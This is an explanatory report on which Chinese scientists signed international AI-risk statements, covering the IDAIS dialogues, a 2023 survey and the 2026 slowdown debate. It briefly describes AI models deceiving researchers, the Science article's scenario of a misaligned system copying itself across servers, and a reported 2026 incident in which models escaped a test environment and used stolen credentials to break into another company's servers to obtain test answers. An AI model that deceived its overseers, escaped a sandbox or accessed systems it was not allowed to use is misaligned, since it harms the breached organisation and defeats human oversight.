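Deception supports a prohibition less directly. Researchers know that models deceive because they have caught them doing it, so the immediate lesson is to improve detection. Deception becomes a reason to stop if models' ability to deceive improves faster than researchers' ability to detect it. Yao's remarks suggest that he considers this possible, but he gave no evidence about which is improving faster.

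Weak governance is mainly a reason for safeguards such as Zhang's registers, audits and shutdown procedures, because governments can improve their rules while development continues. It could justify a temporary halt if the rules fell too far behind development, as Zeng argued in 2023. It would also make a prohibition hard to enforce, since a government too weak to regulate AI companies would struggle to stop them from building superintelligence.

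Countries can cooperate on testing standards or on a ban, but a ban needs cooperation more. Countries still gain something from their own safety standards if one country's are lower, but their restraint achieves very little if one country builds an uncontrollable superintelligence.

Huang's argument for stronger shields supports only safeguards, and his talk of coexistence is hard to reconcile with a prohibition. Xue wants limits on particular dangers and has not asked anyone to give up superintelligence. Neither man is known to have signed the superintelligence statement, and their arguments give no reason to expect that they would. Yao signed it, and his arguments do support a prohibition. Zhang's signature is harder to explain, because nearly all the remedies he had proposed in 2024 were safeguards.

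## Which Chinese scientists signed joint statements with Western colleagues instead?

Chinese and Western scientists have met privately five times since October 2023 in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Each meeting has ended with a joint statement on the dangers of advanced AI. Twenty-five people from mainland Chinese organisations signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. For 17 of them, there is no evidence that they also signed any of the four public statements on extinction risk, a pause, red lines and superintelligence. The best known of the 17 are Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan have signed both IDAIS and public statements.

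### The five meetings

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting together with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Tsinghua AIR, it took place on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The statement came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. This may be why Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly places the scientists' meeting at Bletchley Park too.

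The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to require registration of all models above a certain capability level. They also wanted governments to set red lines and require the immediate shutdown of every copy of a system that crossed one. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Four of the 19 signatories worked in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang.

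Tsinghua AIR reports that more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the meeting and that "some participants" (部分与会者) signed. The list has 19 names, including the organisers', so probably only a few attendees did not sign. Neither account identifies them or gives their reasons.

BAAI co-hosted the second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, where the group specified its red lines. The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify 'red lines' to prevent AI existential risks* quotes the signatories' warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". AGORA, a catalogue of AI policy documents, lists the *Consensus Statement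 on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as "enacted" on 11 March, but the statement has no legal force.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four meetings. Thirteen of the 24 people who signed in Beijing were from mainland organisations, the largest share at any of the four meetings. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang signed again, and Xue, Fu Ying and Huang Tiejun joined them. Wang Zhongyuan, the director of BAAI, and Yang Yaodong, who leads an alignment research group at Peking University, also signed. The other four signatories came from business: Zhang Peng of Z.ai; Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian of the AI company RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian (Tian Suning).

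Huang thus signed a request to prohibit self-improving AI more than two years before he called it "feasible but uncontrollable".

On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. FAR.AI, the American non-profit that then housed the organisers, reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, who is not among the signatories.

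The third meeting was in Venice on 5–8 September 2024. The signatories mainly asked developers to make the case that their most capable models are safe before releasing them. They also wanted countries to agree on emergency plans and fund research into ways of checking each other's claims. Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Wang and Yang Yaodong signed again. The new Chinese signatories were Tang Jie of Z.ai, He Tianxing of Tsinghua, and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Fu, Xue and Zeng took part remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR.

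Zhang Ya-Qin was almost certainly left off the Venice list by mistake. He helped convene the meeting, and his institute's headline on the statement names him. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* also quotes him praising the dialogues' statements.

In July 2025 the series moved to Shanghai, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, co-hosted it. The subject was deception, and the signatories said that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for compulsory safety evaluations, verifiable global red lines, and systems designed to be safe from the start. The last request may reflect Yao's influence, since he had argued for provably safe design at Tsinghua a month earlier.

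Fifteen of the 32 signatories in Shanghai were from mainland organisations. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu, He, Lu and Tian Tian had all signed before. The others were:

- Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry
- Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, which develops large language models
- Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong of Fudan University
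- Xu Wei of Tsinghua and Fu Jie of the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not listed as a signatory. The organisers describe him as a prominent participant, and two of his researchers signed. He may have wanted to avoid committing the laboratory, though he has not said so publicly, or he may have missed the end of the drafting.

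Zeng did not sign the Shanghai statement either, and the organisers do not mention him as a participant. The same year, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge issued a different joint statement about researchers' responsibilities, AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance*.

As in Beijing, the scientists took their statement to senior officials. One of these meetings may have been on 24 July, when Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, received Geoffrey Hinton and other experts, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). The city described them as guests of the World AI Conference, so only the date suggests a connection with IDAIS.

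The fifth meeting, in London on 17–19 April 2026, dealt mainly with people misusing AI. The signatories predicted that within a year groups with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states, and warned that biological misuse would follow. They asked for testing before release and for delays where the tests justify them, with a legal agreement to make both compulsory. The statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the later dangers. Tsinghua University confirms that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, but no one else from China has yet been confirmed as a signatory.

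A dash in the table means the person is not on the list for that meeting. The last column covers the four public statements of 2023 and 2025.

| Person | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 | Public statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | signed | signed | signed | signed | signed | at least one |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | signed | signed | probably signed | signed | signed | at least one |
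| Zeng Yi | signed | signed | signed | – | unknown | at least one |
| Xue Lan | – | signed | signed | signed | unknown | at least one |
| Fu Ying | – | signed | signed | signed | unknown | none found |
| Zhang Hongjiang | signed | signed | signed | – | unknown | none found |
| Huang Tiejun | – | signed | – | – | unknown | at least one |
| Zhang Peng | – | signed | – | – | unknown | at least one |
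| Tang Jie | – | – | signed | – | unknown | at least one |
| Zhou Bowen | – | – | – | attended only | unknown | none found |

### The article in Science

Some of the same people also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which first circulated in October 2023 and appeared in the journal Science on 20 May 2024. Its authors included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and a fourth scholar working in China, Gao Qiqi, then at a university of political science and law in Shanghai.

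The article explains how a well-meaning developer could unintentionally build a system that pursues the wrong goals. Developers train AI with a reward signal, a score for good behaviour, but this score rarely captures everything they want. The system may learn to score well without doing what they intended. Training also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may behave badly in a new situation. The article warns that a capable system with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across the world's servers so that nobody could stop it, and that human extinction is a possible result.

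Like the Oxford signatories, they want a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. They also propose rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. They say governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and, if worrying capabilities appear, to halt it until adequate protections are ready.

This was the closest Yao and Xue had come to asking for a pause, but the halt would depend on evidence about a particular system, whereas the pause letter asked for six months.

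Such a halt could come too late, because tests can miss a dangerous ability. The paper gives this as a reason to put the burden of proof on developers. Russell, a co-author, said that the paper "calls for strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct", according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024).

Xue's institute at Tsinghua supplied a Chinese translation, which the university published a week later. It keeps the extinction warning and the proposed halt, using the ordinary word for "pause" (暂停). But it has governments "manage" (管理) the development of the most capable systems, where the English has "license". It also leaves out whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and it changes "can and should" to "can" in the passage on regulators requiring access to models for auditors. The translators may have been avoiding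 politically sensitive points or just condensing.

### How a negotiated statement differs from an open letter

Chinese participants can change an IDAIS statement before they sign it. The group spent the first half of the Venice meeting on the text, whereas most signatories of the pause letter saw it only when the Future of Life Institute asked for their support. At Ditchley Park, for example, Zeng could have objected to a phrase such as "digital minds". The organisers have not published drafts or minutes, so readers cannot tell whether he or anyone else objected.

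This way of working comes from diplomacy. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published on the same day as the Oxford statement, is a guide for organisers of such meetings. It draws on research into "track II" diplomacy, unofficial talks between people who are close to their governments but do not speak for them, and so can explore a compromise without committing anyone. Fynn Heide went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS.

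Fu suits that role well. The Carnegie Endowment describes her, Yao and Xue as influential experts with strong government and international connections and a formal platform through CnAISDA. Zhang Ya-Qin has said that many governments, "including China", use the IDAIS statements as a reference when they make policy. He gave no example, and as a convener he has an interest in believing this. But if Chinese participants believe it too, they have a practical reason to sign the statements, which they wouldn't have for a petition aimed at the Western public.

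Chinese institutions have also helped host the series in Beijing and Shanghai, and they benefit from doing so. Yao told Yicai in July 2025 that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance, Jin reported. The series is still largely a Western organisation's project, since the Safe AI Forum began inside FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

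The organisers publish each statement in Chinese as well as English, and the two versions can differ. In the English version of the Oxford statement, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but in the Chinese version they believe it will (将对全人类构成生存性风险). The London statement ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake in English, and with hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. The Chinese versions are therefore not simply softened for domestic readers. They make the statements easier to quote in China, but Yao, who taught at Princeton for years, is very unlikely to have needed one to decide whether to sign.

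No IDAIS statement calls for a general halt to AI development, but the Beijing red lines would ban whole classes of AI systems, and the international regime proposed in Venice would eventually do the same.

### How much do these differences explain?

The simplest explanation for many of the signatures is that everyone at a meeting has a chance to sign, while an open letter may never reach a particular professor in Beijing. This would explain much of the difference between the lists even if Chinese scientists had no preference for either format.

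Someone might sign an IDAIS statement but not the pause letter because the IDAIS statement did not call for a general halt. That cannot explain Yao's apparent absence from the extinction statement, which made no demands. He is also unlikely to have found it too alarming, because the Oxford text described AI as a possible existential risk within decades and proposed remedies. If anyone asked him to sign, he may have preferred a text he could help write, but that is a guess.

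The 2025 red lines call gives a rough test of whether content or format matters more. It was a public campaign on the same subject as the Beijing statement and asked for less, since it endorsed no particular red line. All 13 Beijing signatories should have been willing to sign it if only content mattered, but only five did so as individuals: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue and Huang. Wang Zhongyuan and Zhang Peng did not sign in their own names, but the organisations they led signed.

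The remaining non-signatories are Fu, Zhang Hongjiang, Yang Yaodong, Li Hang, Tian Tian and Edward Tian. They may not have received an invitation, may have disliked a public campaign, or may have changed their views in the intervening 18 months. Xue advises China's cabinet and signed, so Fu's official connections as a former vice minister are not enough to explain her absence, even if a foreign campaign launched at the United Nations was conspicuous.

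Private negotiation may make signing easier for company staff, who can agree to limits alongside their competitors. ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder of StepFun both signed IDAIS statements, though neither firm is listed among the organisations supporting the red lines call. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba is listed as a signatory of the first four IDAIS statements.

Zhang Ya-Qin put his name to the one-third share for safety research both at Oxford and in Science, but he asked for only 10% in his own 2024 document. That document repeats the Oxford proposals on registration and shutdown almost word for word. He evidently agreed with those two proposals, while the one-third figure looks more like a compromise he accepted for the sake of a joint text.

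## Who stayed off the lists, and what reasons are on record?

Few prominent people in China have publicly refused to sign. The clearest refusals came in March 2023, when the quantum researcher Jin Xianmin and two technology executives, Du Lan and Zhou Hongyi, rejected the pause letter. Other scientists and executives have since argued against slowing AI down, but mostly in response to the heads of American companies. Most people who did not sign have given no public reason.

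The table separates public refusals to sign from two weaker kinds of evidence, "objection" and "silence". An "objection" is an argument against slowing down AI or worrying about its risks that does not address any of the four statements. "Silence" means only that there is no known comment on the statements.

| Person | Position | What is on record | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin Xianmin | quantum researcher, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | opposed the pause letter (2023) | public refusal |
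| Du Lan | senior vice-president, iFlytek | did not want a stop or slowdown (2023) | public refusal |
| Zhou Hongyi | founder, 360 Security | considered it too early to worry (2023) | public refusal |
| Shen Dou | executive vice-president, Baidu | urged companies to act quickly (2023) | objection |
| Liang Zheng | AI governance scholar, Tsinghua | expected society to adapt (2023), later signed the red lines call | objection |
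| Eric Xu | rotating chairman, Huawei | thought Chinese developers may need to speed up (2026) | objection |
| Gao Wen | director, Peng Cheng Laboratory | called development "paramount" (2026) | objection |
| Gong Ke | head of a Chinese AI strategy institute | wanted evidence and markets to set the pace (2026) | objection |
| Zhang Bo | AI scientist, Tsinghua | has warned about AI in general | silence |
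| Zhou Bowen | director, Shanghai AI Laboratory | has warned about AI in general | silence |
| Liang Wenfeng | chief executive, DeepSeek | has discussed AI safety in general | silence |

### Who rejected the pause letter?

On 30 March 2023, the day after the letter became public, "leading Chinese tech companies" said they did not want a pause or slowdown, according to China Daily (2023). Of the three executives the newspaper quotes, only Du Lan of iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, explicitly rejected a pause. She told the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, that iFlytek was "not willing to see a stop or slowdown" of technology related to GPT-4. She also called the technology a double-edged sword and wanted more work on making AI safe and controllable.

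Shen Dou of Baidu, which had just launched a competitor to ChatGPT, urged firms in China at the same conference to move quickly and deliberate less, but none of his quoted remarks concern the letter. Alibaba and NetEase appear in the article only as companies building similar models. The collective refusal therefore consists of iFlytek and 360, with Baidu as a likely sympathiser.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, responded on the social media platform Weibo. In China Daily's translation, he said that not developing the technology "poses the greatest insecurity". Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, and Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) translate the remark slightly differently, but the substance is the same in all three. Zhou said that Chinese companies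 were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early for them to worry about the risks.

Zhou estimated that 360, which was developing a language model, would not reach GPT-4's level for two years, so the letter would not have stopped him. He was therefore defending the general principle that China must keep developing AI, in which he also had a commercial interest.

Jin Xianmin is the only scientist among the three. He told Global Times that the letter should not call for a halt to technological progress, because human civilisation should be able to move forward. He clearly rejected a halt, but the letter asked for a narrower one that would have let most AI research continue. Jin works on quantum communication, so his opinion is no better evidence of what AI researchers thought than the signature of a materials scientist in Hong Kong.

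The state press had no settled position on the letter that week. *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), a China Daily opinion column published on 3 April, endorsed the request and described a suspension as the only way to keep such systems from becoming uncontrollable, while its photo caption repeated that leading Chinese companies opposed one. There was evidently no official position that the executives who refused were just repeating, or that a scientist who signed was defying.

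### The survey of April 2023

Two research centres directed by Zeng Yi, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, surveyed opinion on the letter in the week after it came out. They reported that 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April. The approximate numbers of people are calculated from the percentages the centres published.

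| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for | 6.88% | 39 |

The centres add the first two groups together, which puts supporters slightly ahead of opponents, 33.04% to 30.57%. But people who expected a pause to have no effect had not endorsed one either, and together with the opponents they make up about 60% of the sample.

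Respondents agreed far more about regulation. Of all respondents, 90.81% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society, as did 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. The question was easy to agree with because it did not specify what the framework would contain or cost. Still, the figures suggest that many opponents accepted the need for rules but did not think a pause was the right remedy.

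The opponents and the people who expected no effect gave four main reasons:

- Large models do more good than harm.
- People should deal with the challenges while development continues.
- A real stop is impossible, and calling for one is "just a show".
- Large models are less impressive than people think, so the fears are pointless. Some respondents added that the state should not tilt its investment towards them.

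Among respondents, 84.1% expected large models to affect them positively, and 86.04% expected a positive effect on society. People outside AI were more worried. Psychologists and cognitive scientists had the highest share expecting harm to society, at 23.52%, but this could be as few as four people out of 17.

The centres describe another of their figures, 45.71%, in two incompatible ways, first as the share of opponents who worked on large models and later as the share of people working on large models who opposed the pause. The arithmetic supports the second description. No whole number of the 173 opponents gives 45.71% (79 people would be 45.66%), but 32 people out of 70 does. A group of 70 also fits the 81.43% of large-model practitioners who wanted compulsory frameworks, which would be 57 people. People working on large models therefore opposed the pause more often than the sample as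 a whole, though fewer than half did.

The centres also attribute one opinion to 0.15% of participants, which is less than one person. Neither slip affects the main results, but they are reasons not to rely on the decimals.

The sample is a bigger problem, because the centres do not explain how they found their respondents, and people chose whether to answer. About 92% already knew about large models and 85% had used them, when ChatGPT was only four months old. The respondents were an interested, well-informed group, so the results cannot be generalised to the Chinese public or to Chinese AI researchers.

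Zeng led the survey and also signed the letter. His centres may have reached people who shared his interest in AI ethics, which would raise support for both the pause and the frameworks. But a campaigner would not invent a result with only a third in favour. If the recruitment favoured Zeng's side, support among comparable people outside his circle was probably even lower.

### Silence

Kai-Fu Lee and Zhu Songchun are two of four well-known figures who are easy to mistake for opponents of the letters. China Daily mentions Lee, a former head of Google China, only as the founder of a start-up that would compete with ChatGPT. The start-up gave him a commercial reason to stay away from a pause, but that isn't a recorded statement of his views. Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, should also be counted as silent unless a statement by him about one of the letters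 is found.

Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen have said a lot about AI risk. Zhang helped found AI research in China in the 1970s and is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Logogram reports that in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, he said people had expected to lose control only once machines were about as intelligent as humans, but had "already lost control" while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to control and easy to fool. He has called for rigorous evaluation and for supervision of AI from research through to use.

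Indifference therefore probably doesn't explain Zhang's absence. He thinks that intelligence and control conflict, and that a machine needs "a certain degree of freedom and initiative" to become intelligent. Someone with that view might doubt that superintelligence could ever meet a requirement that it be controllable. That doubt might lead him to sign a prohibition, or he might think the requirement misconceived. Zhang has not said which applies to him. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells security for AI systems, so he has a business reason to stress the dangers.

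Zhou Bowen's main idea is the "AI-45° Law", under which he wants AI capability and safety to improve at the same rate, following the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. A developer whose models are too capable for their level of safety can return to the diagonal by slowing work on capability, which resembles a pause, or by speeding up work on safety. Zhou could therefore use the law to defend either signing or not signing. His laboratory has put its effort into speeding up safety work, and Logogram credits it with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

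According to CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently discussed artificial general intelligence in public and emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Tang and Z.ai also both signed the red lines call. Leading model developers who take similar public positions on safety can therefore differ on whether they sign.

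Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not on the red lines list, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute did not include Moonshot in its comparison of companies. None of this shows that the three companies declined an invitation.

Those who didn't sign may have been occupied with other concerns. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people in the Chinese industry are still mainly concerned with practical matters such as American chip restrictions, registering their models and copyright in training data. It also reports some resentment. Many Chinese experts think their country already has a fairly complete system of AI rules while the United States has no basic federal framework, and some of them ask why Americans keep leading the conversation on safety. A petition from an American campaign group would not appeal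 to someone who feels that way. This could explain some of the missing names, but nobody has given it as a reason for not signing.

### Responses to the slowdown calls of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* ("Leading figures in AI call on the US government to regulate the pace of AI development") that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build technical and political tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They mainly feared that AI systems would design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

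Fortune's Chinese edition published a translation of Nolan's article on 5 August. The article contains no Chinese reaction, and clear responses from Chinese scientists to the letter are hard to find. One reason may be that the letter is addressed to Washington, so a Chinese employee who signed it would have been petitioning a foreign government.

The Chinese reaction came in September, to an essay by Amodei. On 12 September he argued that leading laboratories must slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly agreed. In the essay, Amodei also asked the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Officials in Beijing likened the plan to a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition"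 would harm global governance of AI.

The harshest Chinese remarks came from a telecoms analyst and two trade researchers, not from AI scientists. All three, quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, saw the proposal as a way to protect American dominance. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026), written with Matt Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment, found that Chinese technology and policy circles as a whole were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it, and that there was much the same scepticism in the United States.

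Senior Chinese scientists joined the debate on 2 December at a Hong Kong forum that Tsinghua co-hosted, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays. Gao Wen, who runs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, answered that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

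Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao would make an exception and restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. The red lines call includes a similar example, a ban on systems that significantly improve themselves without permission. Gao could reject a general slowdown and sign the red lines call without contradicting himself.

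Xue Lan, who had signed that call and was chairing the session, said such exceptions are difficult because the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If he is right, a rule that applies only to dangerous systems may take effect too late, and a government would have to restrict some systems before anyone had shown they were dangerous.

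Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He offered civil aviation as a model because its strict safety rules have not prevented innovation. The comparison supports regulation more than markets, since a regulator must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers. Gong did ask for compulsory reporting of AI accidents and for China and the United States to agree on what counts as one.

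### "There is no way to stop"

Du Lan refused to sign, reasoning that "once tech advances, there is no way to stop or reverse it". The letter's request was only to delay the next step, not to reverse anything.

The sceptics predicted the outcome correctly, because no laboratory announced a pause. Zeng's reply that some progress is better than none is a fair answer to people who thought the pause too short, but not to the 167 respondents who expected it to have no effect.

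A better reply concedes part of the objection. "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledges that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field deliberately, and asks governments to help build them. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Zhang Yizhe signed the pause letter out of a similar concern, wanting the big companies to coordinate better.

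The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Two and a half months later, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and clean up its data, and Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its internal work too. Ma's claim was therefore too sweeping, but Anthropic chose the reasons and dates for its short delay, which is still far from a pause that rivals can verify.

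### Development as a form of security

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", and Zhou Hongyi's argument is much stronger for security than for safety. He said that language models would start a new industrial revolution and make countries more competitive. A country without them could fall behind economically and be easier to attack, and cyber defence, Zhou's business, increasingly needs capable AI.

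The argument does not cover accidents or loss of control, where a more capable system may be more dangerous to the country that built it. Cai Hengjin, the Wuhan professor who signed two of the statements, told the South China Morning Post that people "can't simply pray" for a smarter AI to have compassion for them. He proposed instead that people use the remaining time to develop alongside AI in the metaverse and coach it to be good. This is far too vague to be a safety plan, but he was right that greater capability does not give an AI good intentions.

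In September 2026, Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that American developers, who have much more computing power, may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. He said Chinese companies might therefore need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). He also asked for a balance between developing AI and managing its dangers. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agreed with the premise, saying that people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things".

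Xu is right that researchers learn more from a system they can examine than from one they read about, but they can learn about a system's dangers without building it themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. Any Chinese developer can read about this and check its own test environments without first training an equally capable model. Huawei also makes AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese companies took Xu's advice.

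### Would a slowdown freeze an American lead?

This objection is strong against Amodei's September essay. If American companies slowed down by choice while export controls kept the best chips from their Chinese competitors, the Americans could still stay ahead. Amodei was open about wanting to preserve the lead. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the same companies were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its reporters conclude that the real motive was market dominance, but this does not follow, because a company can both fear a technology and want to make money from it. Such a company might want rules that bind its rivals.

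The objection is much weaker against the four statements, none of which calls for chip controls. The pause letter would instead have given companies behind OpenAI time to catch up. A prohibition on superintelligence would also hold back the leader most, because everyone else could catch up to the forbidden threshold. American companies would keep their larger data centres but could not use them to cross that threshold.

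Some of the Chinese arguments against slowing down also conflict with one another. Xu thinks that Chinese developers are too far behind to see the dangers. Qi's article cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and says the motive for the slowdown is American fear that China will catch up. Both could be true if American companies have much stronger unreleased models, as Xu suspects, but then the published gap shows little about who would gain from a slowdown.

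Even Global Times has published an argument that the signatories could accept. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts warn that winning a race would not protect the winner from the risks of AI. Zeng has made much the same case for cooperation. He and the experts agree more on the problem than on the remedy. The experts concluded that Washington should stop treating AI as a contest, while Zeng concluded that everyone should slow down.

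### Have the signatories exaggerated the danger?

Liang Zheng gave the most careful version of this objection in Wenhui Bao in May 2023. He began with the "Collingridge dilemma", which holds that regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and that changing it once it is in use may be too expensive or come too late. In his view, people had escaped this dilemma many times by adjusting their rules as they went along. He told Shen that manufacturers fitted cars with brakes before selling them widely, later added inspections and certification, and were still "patching" them with airbags a century after the car's invention.

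Liang also thought that large models were far from real intelligence. If intelligence were a ball, he said, AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, would be a pinprick and a large model only the outer layer. He thought governments had responded reasonably quickly. Italy had blocked ChatGPT within four months of its launch, and in April China had published draft rules that required reliable training data, a notice on AI-generated content and liability for harm.

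But he conceded that this technology was developing "too fast" (速度太快了). The concession is serious because his car example depends on having time to adapt. Engineers could learn from each accident and improve the next model because no single crash threatened everyone and cars changed slowly. If a new risk becomes real within weeks, as Shen warns in the article, or if the first serious accident is irreversible, society has little chance to make such corrections.

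His point about intelligence is a weaker reason not to worry. Zeng held much the same view of large models but still wanted a pause, and OpenAI's models did not need to understand the world as people do to break into Hugging Face's servers.

Liang was arguing against alarm, and he did not tell Shen whether he would have signed the pause letter. He was optimistic about adaptation but still supported limits. In his own example, manufacturers fitted brakes before cars went on sale, and in September 2025 he signed the red lines call.

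## What do the signatures show about opinion in China?

The signatures show that a small group of well-placed Chinese scientists takes extreme AI risk seriously, and that the authorities let them say so in public. They don't show how many other Chinese scientists agree or whether the government supports the requests. Official texts now describe some of the same dangers, but none found so far calls for a pause or a prohibition.

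### Four readings of a signature

The simplest reading is that the signatories believe what they signed. Sceptics suggest instead that they want a place among the world's leading experts, or that they are helping to persuade foreigners that China is responsible. A signature might also indicate what Chinese officials tolerate or favour. Several of these readings can be true of the same person, but they lead to different expectations about what that person says elsewhere.

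People who sign out of conviction are likely to have voiced the concern before a campaign approached them. Andrew Yao did so at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, more than a year before he signed the red lines call. He compared AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA). Huang Tiejun had been writing about machines surpassing people since 2015. The case for conviction is weaker for Liang Zheng, who argued against alarm in 2023.

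Logogram considers it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety largely to join a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries", especially if their interest is recent and thin. This motive does not fit the best-known signatories well. By September 2025 Yao had held the Turing Award for a quarter of a century and Zeng Yi had served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, so both were already known abroad. Nor does it fit the obscure signatories of the pause letter, because an entry hundreds of places down a list of thousands brings no prestige. The red lines call, with its invitations and portraits, offered more prestige, so the motive is most plausible for the less famous scholars who signed it.

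*AI's greatest risk*, an opinion column in the Inquirer, expresses the milder version of the suspicion that Chinese talk of AI risk is meant for foreigners. It treats each power's vocabulary of risk as "strategic gamesmanship" and describes China's use of the phrase "global public good" for AI safety as a challenge to Western dominance. According to Singer and colleagues, Xue Lan led the drafting of a 2024 paper on AI safety as a global public good. But the Western scientists who met in Venice that September endorsed the same idea, so no one's motive can be inferred from the phrase.

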